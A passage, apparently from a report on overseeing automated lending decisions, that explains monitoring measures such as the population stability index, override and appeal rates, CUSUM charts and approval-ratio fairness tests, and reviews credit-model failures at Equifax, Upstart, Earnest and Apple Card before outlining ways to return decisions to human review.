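Here a is the actual share in a band, e is the expected share, and Σ means adding the results for all the bands. Suppose the lender divides its original applicants into five equal bands, and the shares then change as follows.

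| Score band | Expected (e) | Actual (a) | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| Second | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.135 |

In this case the applicants' scores have improved. If the shares had moved the other way, with 30% in the lowest band and 10% in the highest, the PSI would still be 0.135. If the default probabilities in the five bands, from lowest to highest, are 15%, 7%, 4.5%, 3% and 1.5%, the average for all applicants starts at 6.2%. It falls to about 4.7% in the first case and rises to about 7.8% in the second. A lender should therefore look at the bands before it reacts to the PSI.

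Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a measure that is easier to explain to executives. The lender adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band. Here the sum is 10 + 15 + 20 + 20 + 20, so the old and new distributions overlap by 85%.

A stable distribution of scores can hide changes in the inputs. If applicants have less secure jobs but smaller debts than earlier applicants did, the two changes may cancel out in the score. The lender should therefore calculate the population stability index (PSI) for each important input as well as for the score.

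A lender should also compare the scores of people who take up its loans with those of people who apply. The OCC described marketing campaigns in which borrowers at each score repaid about as well as predicted. Total losses were still far higher than planned, because people with weaker scores had accepted the offer more often than expected and people with stronger scores less often.

The most serious limitation of PSI is that it contains no information about repayment. If a large employer announces that it will close in six months, its workers' applications may still show the same incomes and payment histories. PSI will then stay low while the workers' chance of default rises.

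### The 0.10 and 0.25 thresholds

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the lender has to rebuild the model. The PSI of 0.135 in the example above therefore calls for investigation.

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis, who named the index and used the thresholds in an example. Lewis didn't derive them from a particular size of shift or allow for chance variation. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, likewise notes that people use the thresholds without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes.

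Chance has a much larger effect in small samples. If the population has not changed, the average PSI is roughly:

average PSI from chance = (number of bands − 1) / number of applicants

For a lender with 50 applicants and ten bands, this is 0.18, above the first threshold. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated such a lender, the PSI reached 0.25 about 24% of the time although nothing had changed. It did so 2% of the time with five bands and never with 500 applicants.

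Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a moderate shift, with a true index of 0.10. A lender with 50 applicants and ten bands would have rebuilt its model 55% of the time, and a lender with 500 applicants almost never. They criticise the thresholds for missing the shift in the larger sample, but the larger lender measures it more accurately, and 0.10 is below the 0.25 threshold for rebuilding. A lender that cares about shifts of this size has reason to set a lower threshold.

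With 10,000 applicants a month and five bands, the example lender would see an average PSI of only 0.0004 by chance alone, and a PSI above 0.00095 in about one month in 20. The customary thresholds are more than 100 times the second figure, so large changes in one group can go unnoticed. Suppose the self-employed applicants are spread evenly across the five bands, and the income fault moves 150 of them down across each boundary between bands. The lowest band gains 150 people and the highest loses 150. The PSI for all applicants is then about 0.002, but for the self-employed alone, whose shares are now 35%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 5% from the lowest band to the highest, it is 0.29.

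A limit based only on chance would catch this fault in the figures for all applicants, but it would also flag trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a lender whose sample of 100,000 customers goes from 50% male to 50.5%. According to a standard statistical test, chance would produce a change at least this large only 0.15% of the time, yet hardly anyone would think the model needed attention.

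Potgieter and colleagues propose that the lender first decide how large a shift it can tolerate in any band, then test whether the actual shift is larger. They use three levels, usually green, amber and red, and let the lender set separate limits on how often it overreacts and underreacts. Testing against a tolerance is better than testing for any change at all, but the tolerance they recommend shrinks as the number of applicants grows. With 10,000 applicants in 20 equal bands, it equals about 15 people in a band of 500, so a large lender would again be investigating small changes.

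The example lender could instead base its tolerance on predicted defaults. It might investigate any change in the mix of scores that moved the predicted default rate by more than a quarter of a percentage point, and apply the same test to each large group of applicants.

### Approval rates and overrides

Approval rates are easy to understand and available as soon as the lender makes its decisions. The income fault reduced the example lender's approval rate from 60% to 58.5%, a drop of about three standard errors, which is enough to justify a closer look.

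Staff may be slower to question a rise in approvals than a fall. The Federal Reserve warned in 2011 that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A sales team that has beaten its target, for example, has little incentive to check whether the model is overstating incomes. The lender should therefore investigate unexpected rises as readily as falls.

Overrides take a little longer to appear, because a reviewer has to read the file first. The OCC wanted banks to set a maximum override rate, record the reason for each override, and phase out any kind they could not show to be effective. Some banks left everyone in the refer band out of the rate, arguing that the model had not made a decision about them. The OCC objected to this common method and recommended treating the top of the band as the cutoff.

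The lender's treatment of the refer band can change its override rate substantially. Suppose the example lender's reviewers read only the 1,500 files in the band and approve 500 of them. If the lender leaves the band out of the calculation, its override rate is zero. If it uses the top of the band as the cutoff, 4,500 applicants fall below it, and the 500 approvals give a low-side rate of 11%, but none of the reviewers' refusals count as overrides. If the system also recorded a provisional decision at the cutoff of 600, the lender would see all 550 reversals from the earlier example.

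In its 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve named two signs that a model might need revision: a high override rate and a record of overrides that consistently improved the model's results. The second is stronger evidence, because a high rate may only mean that reviewers distrust a sound model. But the lender has to wait for repayment data to see whether the overrides were right.

The reasons reviewers record for overrides can signal a problem much sooner than the total number of overrides. If overrides for a wrong income rise from five a month to 25, they have increased fivefold, but the total has risen only from 550 to 570, or about one standard error.

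The 1997 bulletin and the 2011 guidance have not been in force since April 2026. The Federal Reserve's replacement, SR 26-2, does not mention overrides. It refers more generally to monitoring, comparing predictions with outcomes, and feedback from the people who use a model. A bank can still analyse its overrides as part of any of these, but it now has to choose its own test and limits.

Overrides become less informative as the lender reviews fewer files. Under full review, people can find an error in any of the 10,000 files. If they read only the refer band, an error at a score of 580 or 700 will never produce an override. A fall in overrides after a step-down is therefore not evidence that the model has improved, and the lender should calculate a new normal override rate for the files that people still read.

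### Complaints and appeals

Applicants may notice an error that analysts and reviewers have missed. Suppose the lender in the earlier example normally receives about 200 appeals a month. The 75 extra appeals about misread incomes would raise the total to 275, more than five standard errors above normal.

But if only 5% of the 150 wrongly refused people appeal, the lender receives about eight extra appeals, too few to distinguish from chance variation in the total. Eight appeals about the same field would be easier to notice, provided staff record the subject of each appeal consistently. Complaints about prices and delays belong in the same records, because a borrower who pays too much for a loan has no refusal to appeal.

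The number of appeals also depends on what the lender includes in its refusal notices. If the lender starts showing applicants the data behind a refusal, more of them will find mistakes, and appeals may double even though the model is no worse. Appeals can also fall without any improvement in the model if the lender makes its appeal form harder to find. A change in the share of appeals that succeed can help distinguish these cases from a new fault in the model.

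Applicants are unlikely to report errors in their favour. Someone who gets a loan because the software overstated their income has no reason to complain, and the lender may not learn of the error until the borrower misses a payment.

### Early missed payments and defaults

A calibration test compares the number of defaults with the number the model predicted. The example lender expects 180 defaults from the 6,000 loans it makes in a month. Suppose there are 240:

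standard error = √(6,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 13.2

(240 − 180) / 13.2 ≈ 4.5 standard errors

If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would almost never produce such a large excess. But the lender gets this result a year late. If the following 12 months' loans are just as bad, they will produce 720 extra defaults, at a cost of $2.16 million.

The lender can get an earlier warning by counting late payments. Suppose 30 of a month's 6,000 loans are normally at least 60 days late after three months, and the count rises to 45. The standard error is about 5.5, so the increase is about 2.7 times that. A count that high would occur by chance in about one month in 160. If the lender acts on this warning, it will have made only three more months of bad loans, and the 180 extra defaults will cost $540,000.

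The early test is less reliable, though. Late payments in this example are 50% above normal, while defaults are only a third above the forecast. If late payments had also risen by a third, from 30 to 40, the excess would have been 1.8 standard errors, which is not unusual. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance recommended early-warning measures for models that forecast over long periods, but to supplement, not replace, tests of the full results.

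The lender should also check that the share of borrowers who are behind on payments falls steadily from the weakest scores to the strongest. Cai (2024), an auditor at a digital bank in China, describes in *Continuous Auditing and Risk Monitoring* how an auditor can do this six months after a bank changes customers' credit limits. Cai also uses a simple machine-learning method to look for groups with unusually high late-payment rates. In Cai's illustration, an auditor follows up groups of at least 500 borrowers whose rate is at least three times the average.

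Those limits would miss the problem with loans to sole traders described earlier. The group was large enough, with 900 loans, but its default rate of 6% was only 1.8 times the average for all the lender's loans. That rate was twice what the model had predicted. Comparing a group's default rate with the model's forecast for that group is a better test of the model than comparing it with the rate for other borrowers.

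The lender needs to test a model's default forecasts as well as its ranking of borrowers, because defaults can rise at every score without changing the ranking. In an example from the OCC, there were originally 60 good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200, and later only 30. The probability of default at that score had doubled, from about 1.6% to 3.2%. A lender could miss such a change if it accepted the argument, which model developers often made, that a model was still valid if it ranked people correctly.

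Finally, excess defaults may come from the economy rather than a fault in the model. With the correlation of 0.001 between borrowers used earlier, the standard error for 6,000 loans rises from 13 defaults to about 35, so an excess of 60 is only 1.7 standard errors. The lender's forecast was still too low, but a mildly bad year for all borrowers could explain the excess. Comparing its results with those of similar lenders would help show whether the model was at fault.

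### Control charts and the cost of false alarms

A lender that runs these tests every month has to decide how large an excess should trigger an alarm. Factories have long made this kind of decision with control charts, which plot a figure over time with limits above and below its expected value. The limits are often three standard errors away, so a stable process crosses one by chance only about once in 370 readings.

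This kind of chart is good at catching a sudden large change but slow to catch a small, lasting one, because it treats each month separately. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive months:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this month's excess in standard errors − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 each month keeps small chance variations from building up, and the total cannot fall below zero. The lender raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, such as 4. The table shows four months in which the lender expects 30 late loans and finds somewhat more.

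| Month | Late loans | Excess in standard errors | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 41 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 37 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 42 | 2.2 | 5.0 |

No single month comes close to three standard errors, so an ordinary control chart would not raise an alarm, but the CUSUM total passes 4 in the fourth month.

A lower limit gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. The next table compares rules for detecting a lasting rise of one standard error, which for late payments means about 18% more than expected. Its figures apply when monthly results vary independently, and they include only alarms about increases.

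| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| One month above 2 standard errors | 44 months | 6 months |
| One month above 3 standard errors | 62 years | 44 months |
| CUSUM total above 4 | 28 years | 8 months |
| CUSUM total above 5 | 78 years | 10 months |

The CUSUM with a limit of 4 takes only about two months longer than the first rule to detect the rise, and gives far fewer false alarms. In practice there will be more alarms than the table shows, because a weak economy can raise late payments for several months in a row.

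A lender will also get more false alarms as it tracks more figures. If it tracks 50 figures and investigates any that is more than two standard errors too high, it will get about one false alarm a month. With the CUSUM rule, it will get about one every seven months. Too many false alarms can lead staff to ignore a real alarm.

The right limit for a signal depends on what the lender does when the signal crosses it. Comparing 20 files with the original documents takes an analyst about seven hours, so the lender can do that once a month even if it finds nothing wrong. Going back to full review costs about $127,000 a month more than reading a 5% sample. The lender should therefore set a low limit for an investigation and a higher one for re-escalation, a return to closer human review. It should write down both limits in advance, because a manager who sees the figures first may be tempted to explain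 them away.

An investigation will go faster if the lender has kept a log of events that could affect its figures, such as new advertising, changes to the cutoff and software updates. In 1997 the OCC recommended keeping one and noted that many banks did not.

### Gaps between groups

A model can pass all of these tests and still treat one group worse than another. The earliest available measure of this is the adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by another's, which the lender can calculate as soon as it has made its decisions. A ratio below 0.80 commonly triggers an investigation, a threshold borrowed from US employment guidelines, though Upstart agreed to look for alternative models when the ratio fell below 0.90.

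One month's ratio can be misleading. If the example lender's earlier ratio of 0.82 came from 1,000 Black applicants and 6,000 white applicants, chance could plausibly put it between about 0.77 and 0.88. With 100 Black applicants, the range would be about 0.66 to 0.98. For small groups, combining several months of decisions would give the lender a more reliable ratio.

Improving a model's accuracy does not necessarily narrow the gap either. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The simplest model had a ratio of 0.67 for a disadvantaged group, while a more accurate neural network had a ratio of 0.58. Alcarva raised the ratio to about 0.85 with methods that reduced accuracy only slightly. A lender that monitored only the accuracy of its default forecasts would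 have considered the neural network an improvement.

A low ratio may reflect real differences in default risk, and a ratio near 1 doesn't show that the model assesses both groups accurately. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the returns from each group in their audit of a US online lending platform. They argue that a lender that prices loans correctly for risk should earn similar returns from each group. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender has overcharged that group.

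One study examined 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019 without human intervention. The annual return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. So Black borrowers and men paid less than their risk justified, while women paid more.

The likely cause was poor calibration. The platform didn't share its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built a model from the same data. Their model underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. They also found that, among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers and women less often than men. This suggests that the platform's own model had the same fault.

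Approved borrowers in two groups can default at different rates even when the lender applies the same standard to both, so comparing default rates alone is not a good test of whether the standards differ. Suppose a lender predicts risk perfectly and approves everyone with a default probability below 10%. If most approved members of one group are close to 10% and most of another are close to 2%, the first group will default more often.

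Coots and colleagues could correct the calibration by adding race and gender to their model, which US law does not allow a lender to do. The corrected model would have approved three percentage points fewer Black applicants, which would have lowered their adverse impact ratio if nothing else changed. Making forecasts more accurate for each group can therefore widen the gap in approvals. A lender has to decide whether accuracy or the approval gap matters more, because no single figure measures both.

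The returns test has limits too. It covers prices but not approvals, so a lender that refused Black applicants at random but charged approved borrowers fairly would pass. Coots and colleagues also had to estimate borrowers' race and gender from their names. The test needs years of repayment data, so it can confirm a problem but can't give early warning of one. The example lender could calculate approval ratios every month or quarter, compare late payments with forecasts for each group after three months, and compare returns once the loans have ended.

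### The US law on disparate impact

Until this year, US courts applied disparate impact under both the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, as Coots and colleagues describe. Courts accepted differences in creditworthiness as a justification for gaps between groups, but not market forces such as some borrowers' willingness to pay more.

Examiners have not always applied a strict test. In 1997, the OCC said it would accept a variable that was statistically related to repayment and had an understandable connection to an applicant's creditworthiness.

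The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* rule, in force since July, rejects disparate-impact claims under that Act, with one narrow exception. According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), a neutral practice can still break the law if the lender designs or applies it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disadvantage people. The exception would probably not cover a machine-learning model that combined ordinary variables into a stand-in for race without anyone intending it.

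The rule followed President Trump's executive orders telling agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement lower priority, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Consumer groups, vendors sue CFPB over changes to fair lending enforcement* (2026). The CFPB had stopped using disparate impact before the rule took effect. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau told Congress in the spring it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

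The legal dispute is about the Act's wording. The CFPB argues that the text does not mention effects, and that regulators originally relied on the law's legislative history to include disparate impact. The plaintiffs in the first lawsuit reply that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and that the Supreme Court read similar words in employment law as covering effects. Mondaq reports that lenders are subject to the rule for now because the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend it during the case.

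The rule changes neither state law nor the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The three states mentioned earlier still recognise disparate impact, and Leung (2026) adds New York to the list. A lender that makes personal loans in those states therefore has a legal reason to measure gaps between groups of applicants there, and it would save little by excluding applicants from other states.

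## How established credit models have failed

A lender that has cut its reviews depends on someone noticing and acting on these signals in time. In 2022, the credit bureau Equifax began investigating a data fault within five days but took another 17 days to finish the repair. In 2025, Massachusetts accused a student lender of failing to check for unfair results in a lending process that had relied on AI models since 2014. Case review works much better for some kinds of fault than for others, so the cause of each failure matters as much as its size.

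### A data fault at Equifax

On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores for lenders. Some models on the server use facts that depend on the date, such as whether a borrower has been 60 days late on a credit card. After the change, the server calculated these facts from a fixed date instead of the current one, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025). Scoring formulas, including FICO's, then used the incorrect facts and produced incorrect scores. The CFPB found that Equifax had put test code into live use.

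The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024) dates the start of Equifax's investigation to March 22, the partial fix to April 6 and the full fix to April 8. It doesn't identify what prompted the investigation. Disclosure began only in May, according to Insurance Journal's *Equifax May Face Class-Action Suit After Credit-Score Glitch* (2022). Equifax notified the affected lenders and insurers that summer, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*. Until a lender heard about the fault, it had no reason to reconsider the applicants it had refused.

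Equifax concluded that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. A lower score changes a decision only if it takes the applicant below a cutoff or into a more expensive price band. At the example lender, a score ten points too low would turn an approval into a refusal only for people who should have scored from 600 to 609. Equifax said in 2022 that a change in someone's score had not necessarily affected a credit decision.

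The lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against Equifax alleged that a lender had pre-approved her in January 2022 for a car loan at $350 a month, but that she ended up paying $504 after her score came back 130 points lower, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Seeks Dismissal In 'Glitch' Lawsuit*.

Most lenders would have struggled to find Equifax's error in their own figures. About 88% of mortgage scores from the affected server were correct and fewer than 1% changed by more than 20 points, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores*. Even if every error had lowered a score, the average would have dropped by only about one point. The example lender receives about 7,000 applications in three weeks, so if its applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 80 points, chance alone typically moves the three-week average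 by about as much.

Equifax could have found the fault before releasing the code. If 12% of scores were wrong, running 25 saved files through the old and new code would have had a 96% chance of showing at least one difference. The test would have needed a different date from the one fixed in the code, or the results would have matched. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) describes a similar comparison that Equifax made afterwards, when it simulated corrected scores to work out whom the fault had affected.

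Loan reviewers would have had little chance of finding the fault either. The payment history in a file could be accurate while the score was wrong, so even an applicant who checked her credit report might have found nothing to dispute. A reviewer might have questioned a 130-point fall since January with no new missed payments, but only if the lender had kept the earlier score.

Case review would have worked better against another coding error that Equifax made that month. The error duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files, and a careful reviewer could have noticed the same debt listed twice. Equifax corrected the code on April 12 but was still removing duplicates in November. In the process, it found another 10,000 that its systems had created since at least January 2020.

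The CFPB also found that Equifax, which processes about 765,000 disputes a month, handled borrowers' disputes badly. In the vast majority, it accepted the data supplier's answer without any review, even when the borrower's documents cast doubt on that answer. A lender that responds to an appeal by asking the bureau to check an entry may therefore get the original mistake back, so the lender's own reviewer needs to read the applicant's documents too.

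Equifax agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting the findings. The $15 million penalty covers the wrong scores and the handling of disputes (CFPB, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*). In August 2026, a federal court gave preliminary approval to a separate $100 million settlement for about 4 million people (Orrick, *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement*, 2026). That is $25 each before legal costs if everyone claims. The class includes anyone whose score or underlying data differed because of the fault, whether or not they lost a loan because of it.

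State settlements have also changed how Equifax must check its systems. Pennsylvania requires it to review and test code changes before release if they could harm people's scores. New York requires it to monitor customers' incident reports at least once a week, according to Newsday. Both requirements are system-level oversight, and the weekly check would help Equifax notice when several lenders report the same problem.

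### Changes in the economy

The Covid-19 pandemic changed borrowers' circumstances, which can make a credit model less accurate even when its software has no fault. In a Bank of England survey in August 2020, about 35% of banks said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). The survey covered 26 banks, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets (Bank of England, 2021, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*), so 35% is about nine banks.

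The survey is weak evidence about credit models because it covered all uses of machine learning and didn't measure how much worse the models had become. It also doesn't show that machine learning coped worse than older methods. Bholat and colleagues point to rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers pause or reduce payments, and note that banks had to recalibrate their traditional models too. The banks answered about five months into the pandemic, before any loan made during it could complete a 12-month outcome window.

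Forbearance, such as a payment break, can hide a problem from the people monitoring a model. Suppose 30 of the example lender's 6,000 new borrowers are normally 60 days late after three months, and in a crisis the number would rise to 45. If 20 of those 45 agree a payment break first and the lender doesn't count them as late, the number of late loans it records falls from the usual 30 to 25, even though 50% more borrowers are in difficulty. A lender needs to count payment breaks alongside late payments.

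Review by a loan officer might have helped with some applications. In April 2020, an officer could have known that an applicant's employer had closed its restaurants, while the model had only payslips from before the closure. But the officer could not have known how long the restaurants would stay closed or how much support the government would provide.

Banks made Bounce Back Loans to UK businesses without assessing their creditworthiness, because the government guaranteed the full amount. Repayment of those loans therefore doesn't show how well the banks' models or reviewers judged credit risk. The Bank of England mainly recommended more continuous monitoring and validation instead of occasional tests.

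Evidence from Italy suggests that staff who know a borrower can respond to a crisis differently from a model. *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025) compares how different banks treated the same firm in the same quarter, using data on 170,645 firms that each borrowed from at least two banks. Nine of the 124 banks used AI to help assess borrowers at the start of 2019, and 14 of 117 did by the end of 2020.

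Before the pandemic, banks without AI scoring tended to give their long-standing customers less new credit and charge them more, perhaps because those customers would have struggled to switch banks. In 2020, these banks tended to increase lending to such customers by 1.36% and reduce their interest rates by 0.09 percentage points. Banks with AI scoring did not significantly change how they treated long-standing customers.

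This doesn't mean that the AI banks' models failed. Their long-standing customers had received better terms before the pandemic, and the two kinds of bank offered similar terms during it. Gambacorta and colleagues measured lending and interest rates, not defaults or the models' accuracy, so they can't show whether the extra lending was wise. Government guarantees also covered many of the new loans. But a lender that relies on staff to support established customers through a bad year should check whether its model lets them do so.

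Some lenders build economic signals into the model so that it can adjust without staff having to act first. Upstart launched Model 22, a new version of its model, in early May 2025. Upstart's conversion rate, the share of applications that become loans, rose from 19% in the first quarter to 23.9% in the second. The company's index of economic conditions then rose modestly in July and August. Upstart told investors that the model approved fewer applicants and set higher interest rates, and that the conversion rate fell to 20.6% (Upstart, 2025).

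Upstart made 428,056 loans in the third quarter, but it would have made about 69,000 more from the same applications at the earlier conversion rate. The model rejected some of these applicants, while others probably turned down a more expensive offer. The company lent $2.9 billion, less than the $3.3 billion analysts expected, and its shares fell 14.8%.

In its results, Upstart said its platform was performing "exactly as designed". Pape's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* reports that the chief executive, Dave Girouard, also described the model as "overreacting". Both could be right, because a model can follow its design and still react too strongly. American Banker quotes Paul Gu of Upstart attributing the change partly to real volatility and partly to the model's design and sampling variance. One analyst, Hecht, found the explanation confusing and at odds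 with the wider market.

A model that uses a small amount of recent data can react to sampling variance as if the economy had changed. Suppose a model tracks 5,000 recent loans, of which 50 are normally late, and one month 60 are late. Chance alone would produce a count that high about one month in 11. If the model then raises everyone's default probability by a fifth, the example lender's cutoff in effect rises by about five points, and the lender refuses people it would have approved the month before.

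The lender could instead set the model to respond only after three months of data. By then, 180 loans would be late where the model had predicted 150, a gap that chance would produce only about one time in 100. But if the economy really was getting worse, the lender would have underpriced three months of loans.

It is therefore hard to know whether the Upstart model made a mistake. If unemployment had risen sharply that autumn, approving fewer loans might have saved investors money. A reviewer reading one application would have seen a slightly higher risk estimate, with no good way to judge it, while an analyst could have noticed the fall in approvals within weeks. Model 22 was only about two months old when the economic signals began to rise, so it had almost no track record of its own.

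### Unfair rules and human discretion

A lending process can also treat people unfairly for years without a coding error or an economic shock. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims about its lending (Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state alleged that Earnest had failed to reduce the risk that its AI models would disadvantage non-white and non-citizen applicants. Earnest had used such models since 2014 in a three-stage process with knockout rules (ABA Banking Journal, *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M*, 2025).

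A knockout rule refuses everyone who meets some condition, whatever their score. It can create a gap in approval rates between groups that tests of the model alone would miss. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and a knockout rule refuses 200 from the first group and 50 from the second. The model then approves 60% of the remaining applicants in both groups. The model alone has an adverse impact ratio of 1, but the lender has approved 480 people from the first group and 570 from the second, a ratio of 0.84.

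The claims also covered decisions made by people. According to National Law Review, the state alleged that Earnest's override processes, like its models, lacked appropriate oversight and that the company had failed to assess them for discriminatory effects. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* reports that the state blamed manual underwriting, too, for harm to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. If the allegations were right, sending more files to the same staff could have made the problem worse.

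A comparison of approval rates between groups could have revealed such a gap within months. The public accounts don't establish how long any unfair treatment lasted. Earnest had used AI models for about 11 years when it settled, but it may have changed its models and rules several times. The case ended in a settlement rather than a court order, so the claims remain allegations. The settlement requires Earnest to maintain a detailed governance structure for its models, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025).

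The 2019 complaints about Apple Card show that a public outcry can be wrong about the cause of a problem. Customers said on social media that the card, for which Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions, discriminated against women. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak wrote that his credit limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets, according to PaymentsJournal.

New York's financial regulator analysed data on about 400,000 Apple Card applicants in the state and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, according to Crowdfund Insider (2021). Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, according to FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*. But two people who share all their money can still have different credit histories, for example if most of their past loans were in one person's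 name, and the comparison doesn't show whether such differences reflect earlier disadvantages. The head of the regulator said that access to credit was still unequal and that the laws on credit scoring and discrimination needed strengthening.

The regulator did find poor customer service and a lack of transparency, according to Banking Dive. Approved customers had to wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms, a policy the companies changed after the investigation began. Wozniak had also complained that it was hard to reach a person who could make a correction. The complaints were wrong about unlawful discrimination but were a good reason to improve appeals. A trained employee with both spouses' credit reports might have explained the difference in one conversation, or found an error. The card was only three months old at the time, so the case is weak evidence of how models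 perform after years of use.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Type of problem | First known signal | Time to respond | Would case review have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, 2022 | Data fault | Not disclosed | 5 days to investigate, 22 to fix | Unlikely, except for very large falls in score |
| UK banks, 2020 | Economic shift | Not reported | Unknown | Sometimes, if the reviewer knew about a lost job or closed business |
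| Upstart, 2025 | Reaction to an economic shift, and perhaps a design fault | A rise in the economic index, then a fall in conversions | Unclear | No |
| Earnest, to 2025 | Alleged design faults and poor human discretion | Not disclosed | Up to 11 years | Unlikely, since the claims also covered human decisions |
| Apple Card, 2019 | Poor service, with no unlawful discrimination found | Complaints on social media | About 16 months for the regulator to report | Yes, for customers who wanted an explanation or correction |

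System-level oversight was the better protection against the wrong scores at Equifax, the fall in conversions at Upstart and the alleged disparities at Earnest. But three cases are too few to show how often established models fail, or whether they become more or less likely to fail with age, and nobody has counted the models that worked well over the same period. None of the cases involves an AI agent deciding loans, so they are weak evidence of how risky one would be.

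Publicised cases probably also make case review look less effective than it is. The public learned about most of these problems through lawsuits, regulators or customers' complaints. A lender that finds a fault in its first week and repairs the damage has little reason to announce it. Suppose 100 lenders each have a serious fault, and reviewers catch 80 of the faults before they do much harm. If only five faults become public, all from the other 20, every publicised case will be one that reviewers missed.

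## How a lender returns decisions to human review

A lender that notices a fault early can still respond badly, for instance by sending files to reviewers who can't detect the fault or by relying on reviewers who have left. Suppose the example lender has reached the fourth stage of the path described earlier. Its model decides alone, people read a 5% sample (500 files) afterwards, and only two of the original 24 reviewers remain. In January the lender starts accepting applications from four brokers. This new sales channel brings in 800 of its 10,000 monthly applications, and the model approves 480 of those 800.

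Normally about 0.5% of borrowers are at least 60 days late after three months, which would be about seven of the 1,440 loans the lender made through the broker channel from January to March. At the end of June the lender counts 14. Chance alone would produce a count that high about one time in 60. By then the lender has made another 1,440 loans through the same brokers.

### From the alarm to a response

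Someone first has to check that the payments are actually late. If a broker entered the wrong bank details, automatic payments could have failed for borrowers who had the money. Calling all 14 borrowers would take about five hours.

The lender then looks for the smallest group that contains the problem. Here the 14 late loans are spread evenly across the brokers, and the rate of late payment in other channels is normal, so that group is the whole broker channel. If ten of the 14 had come through one broker with a quarter of the applications, the lender could have reviewed only that broker's 200 files a month, which would take 67 hours. An analyst compares the 14 files with bank statements and finds that several borrowers earned much less than their applications stated.

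The lender could have looked for this in January. When a bank extends a model beyond its original application, the Federal Reserve regards it as sound practice to consider analyzing the new use further and to review the existing controls.

The lender now has five main responses, which the table applies to the channel.

| Response | What changes | Review hours a month | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
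| Larger sample | People read 25% of files afterwards instead of 5% | 67 | The cause is unknown and the harm looks small |
| Wider refer band | A person decides the 30% of applications nearest the cutoff | 80 | The errors are mostly in borderline cases |
| Approval of every decision | A person decides all 800 | 267 | Reviewers can see the fault |
| Older model or simple rules | Another method decides, with the usual 5% sample | 13 | The current model or one of its data sources is faulty |
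| Halt | The lender makes no new loans in the channel | None | The harm is serious and nothing else contains it |

A lender doesn't have to try these in order. If a data feed fails completely, it should stop using the feed that day.

The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, sets out similar options in *Model risk management principles for banks*. It asks banks to consider restricting a model that has significant faults or is likely to breach its performance limits, for example by allowing it only under strict controls or banning it for certain purposes. For important models, the guidance also suggests alternative models, closer review and more frequent monitoring once results cross a set threshold.

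Halting the channel costs the lender more if the alarm is false. At $200 earned per repaid loan and $3,000 lost per default, a channel loan earns $104 on average if 3% of borrowers default, but only $8 if 6% do. The model would approve 480 applications a month, so halting the channel would cost about $50,000 a month if the alarm were false and less than $4,000 if defaults had doubled. Having a person read those applications costs $6,400 a month in either case. That is a reasonable price while the lender finds out whether defaults have doubled, provided the reviewers can recognise the bad loans.

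### Older models and simple rules

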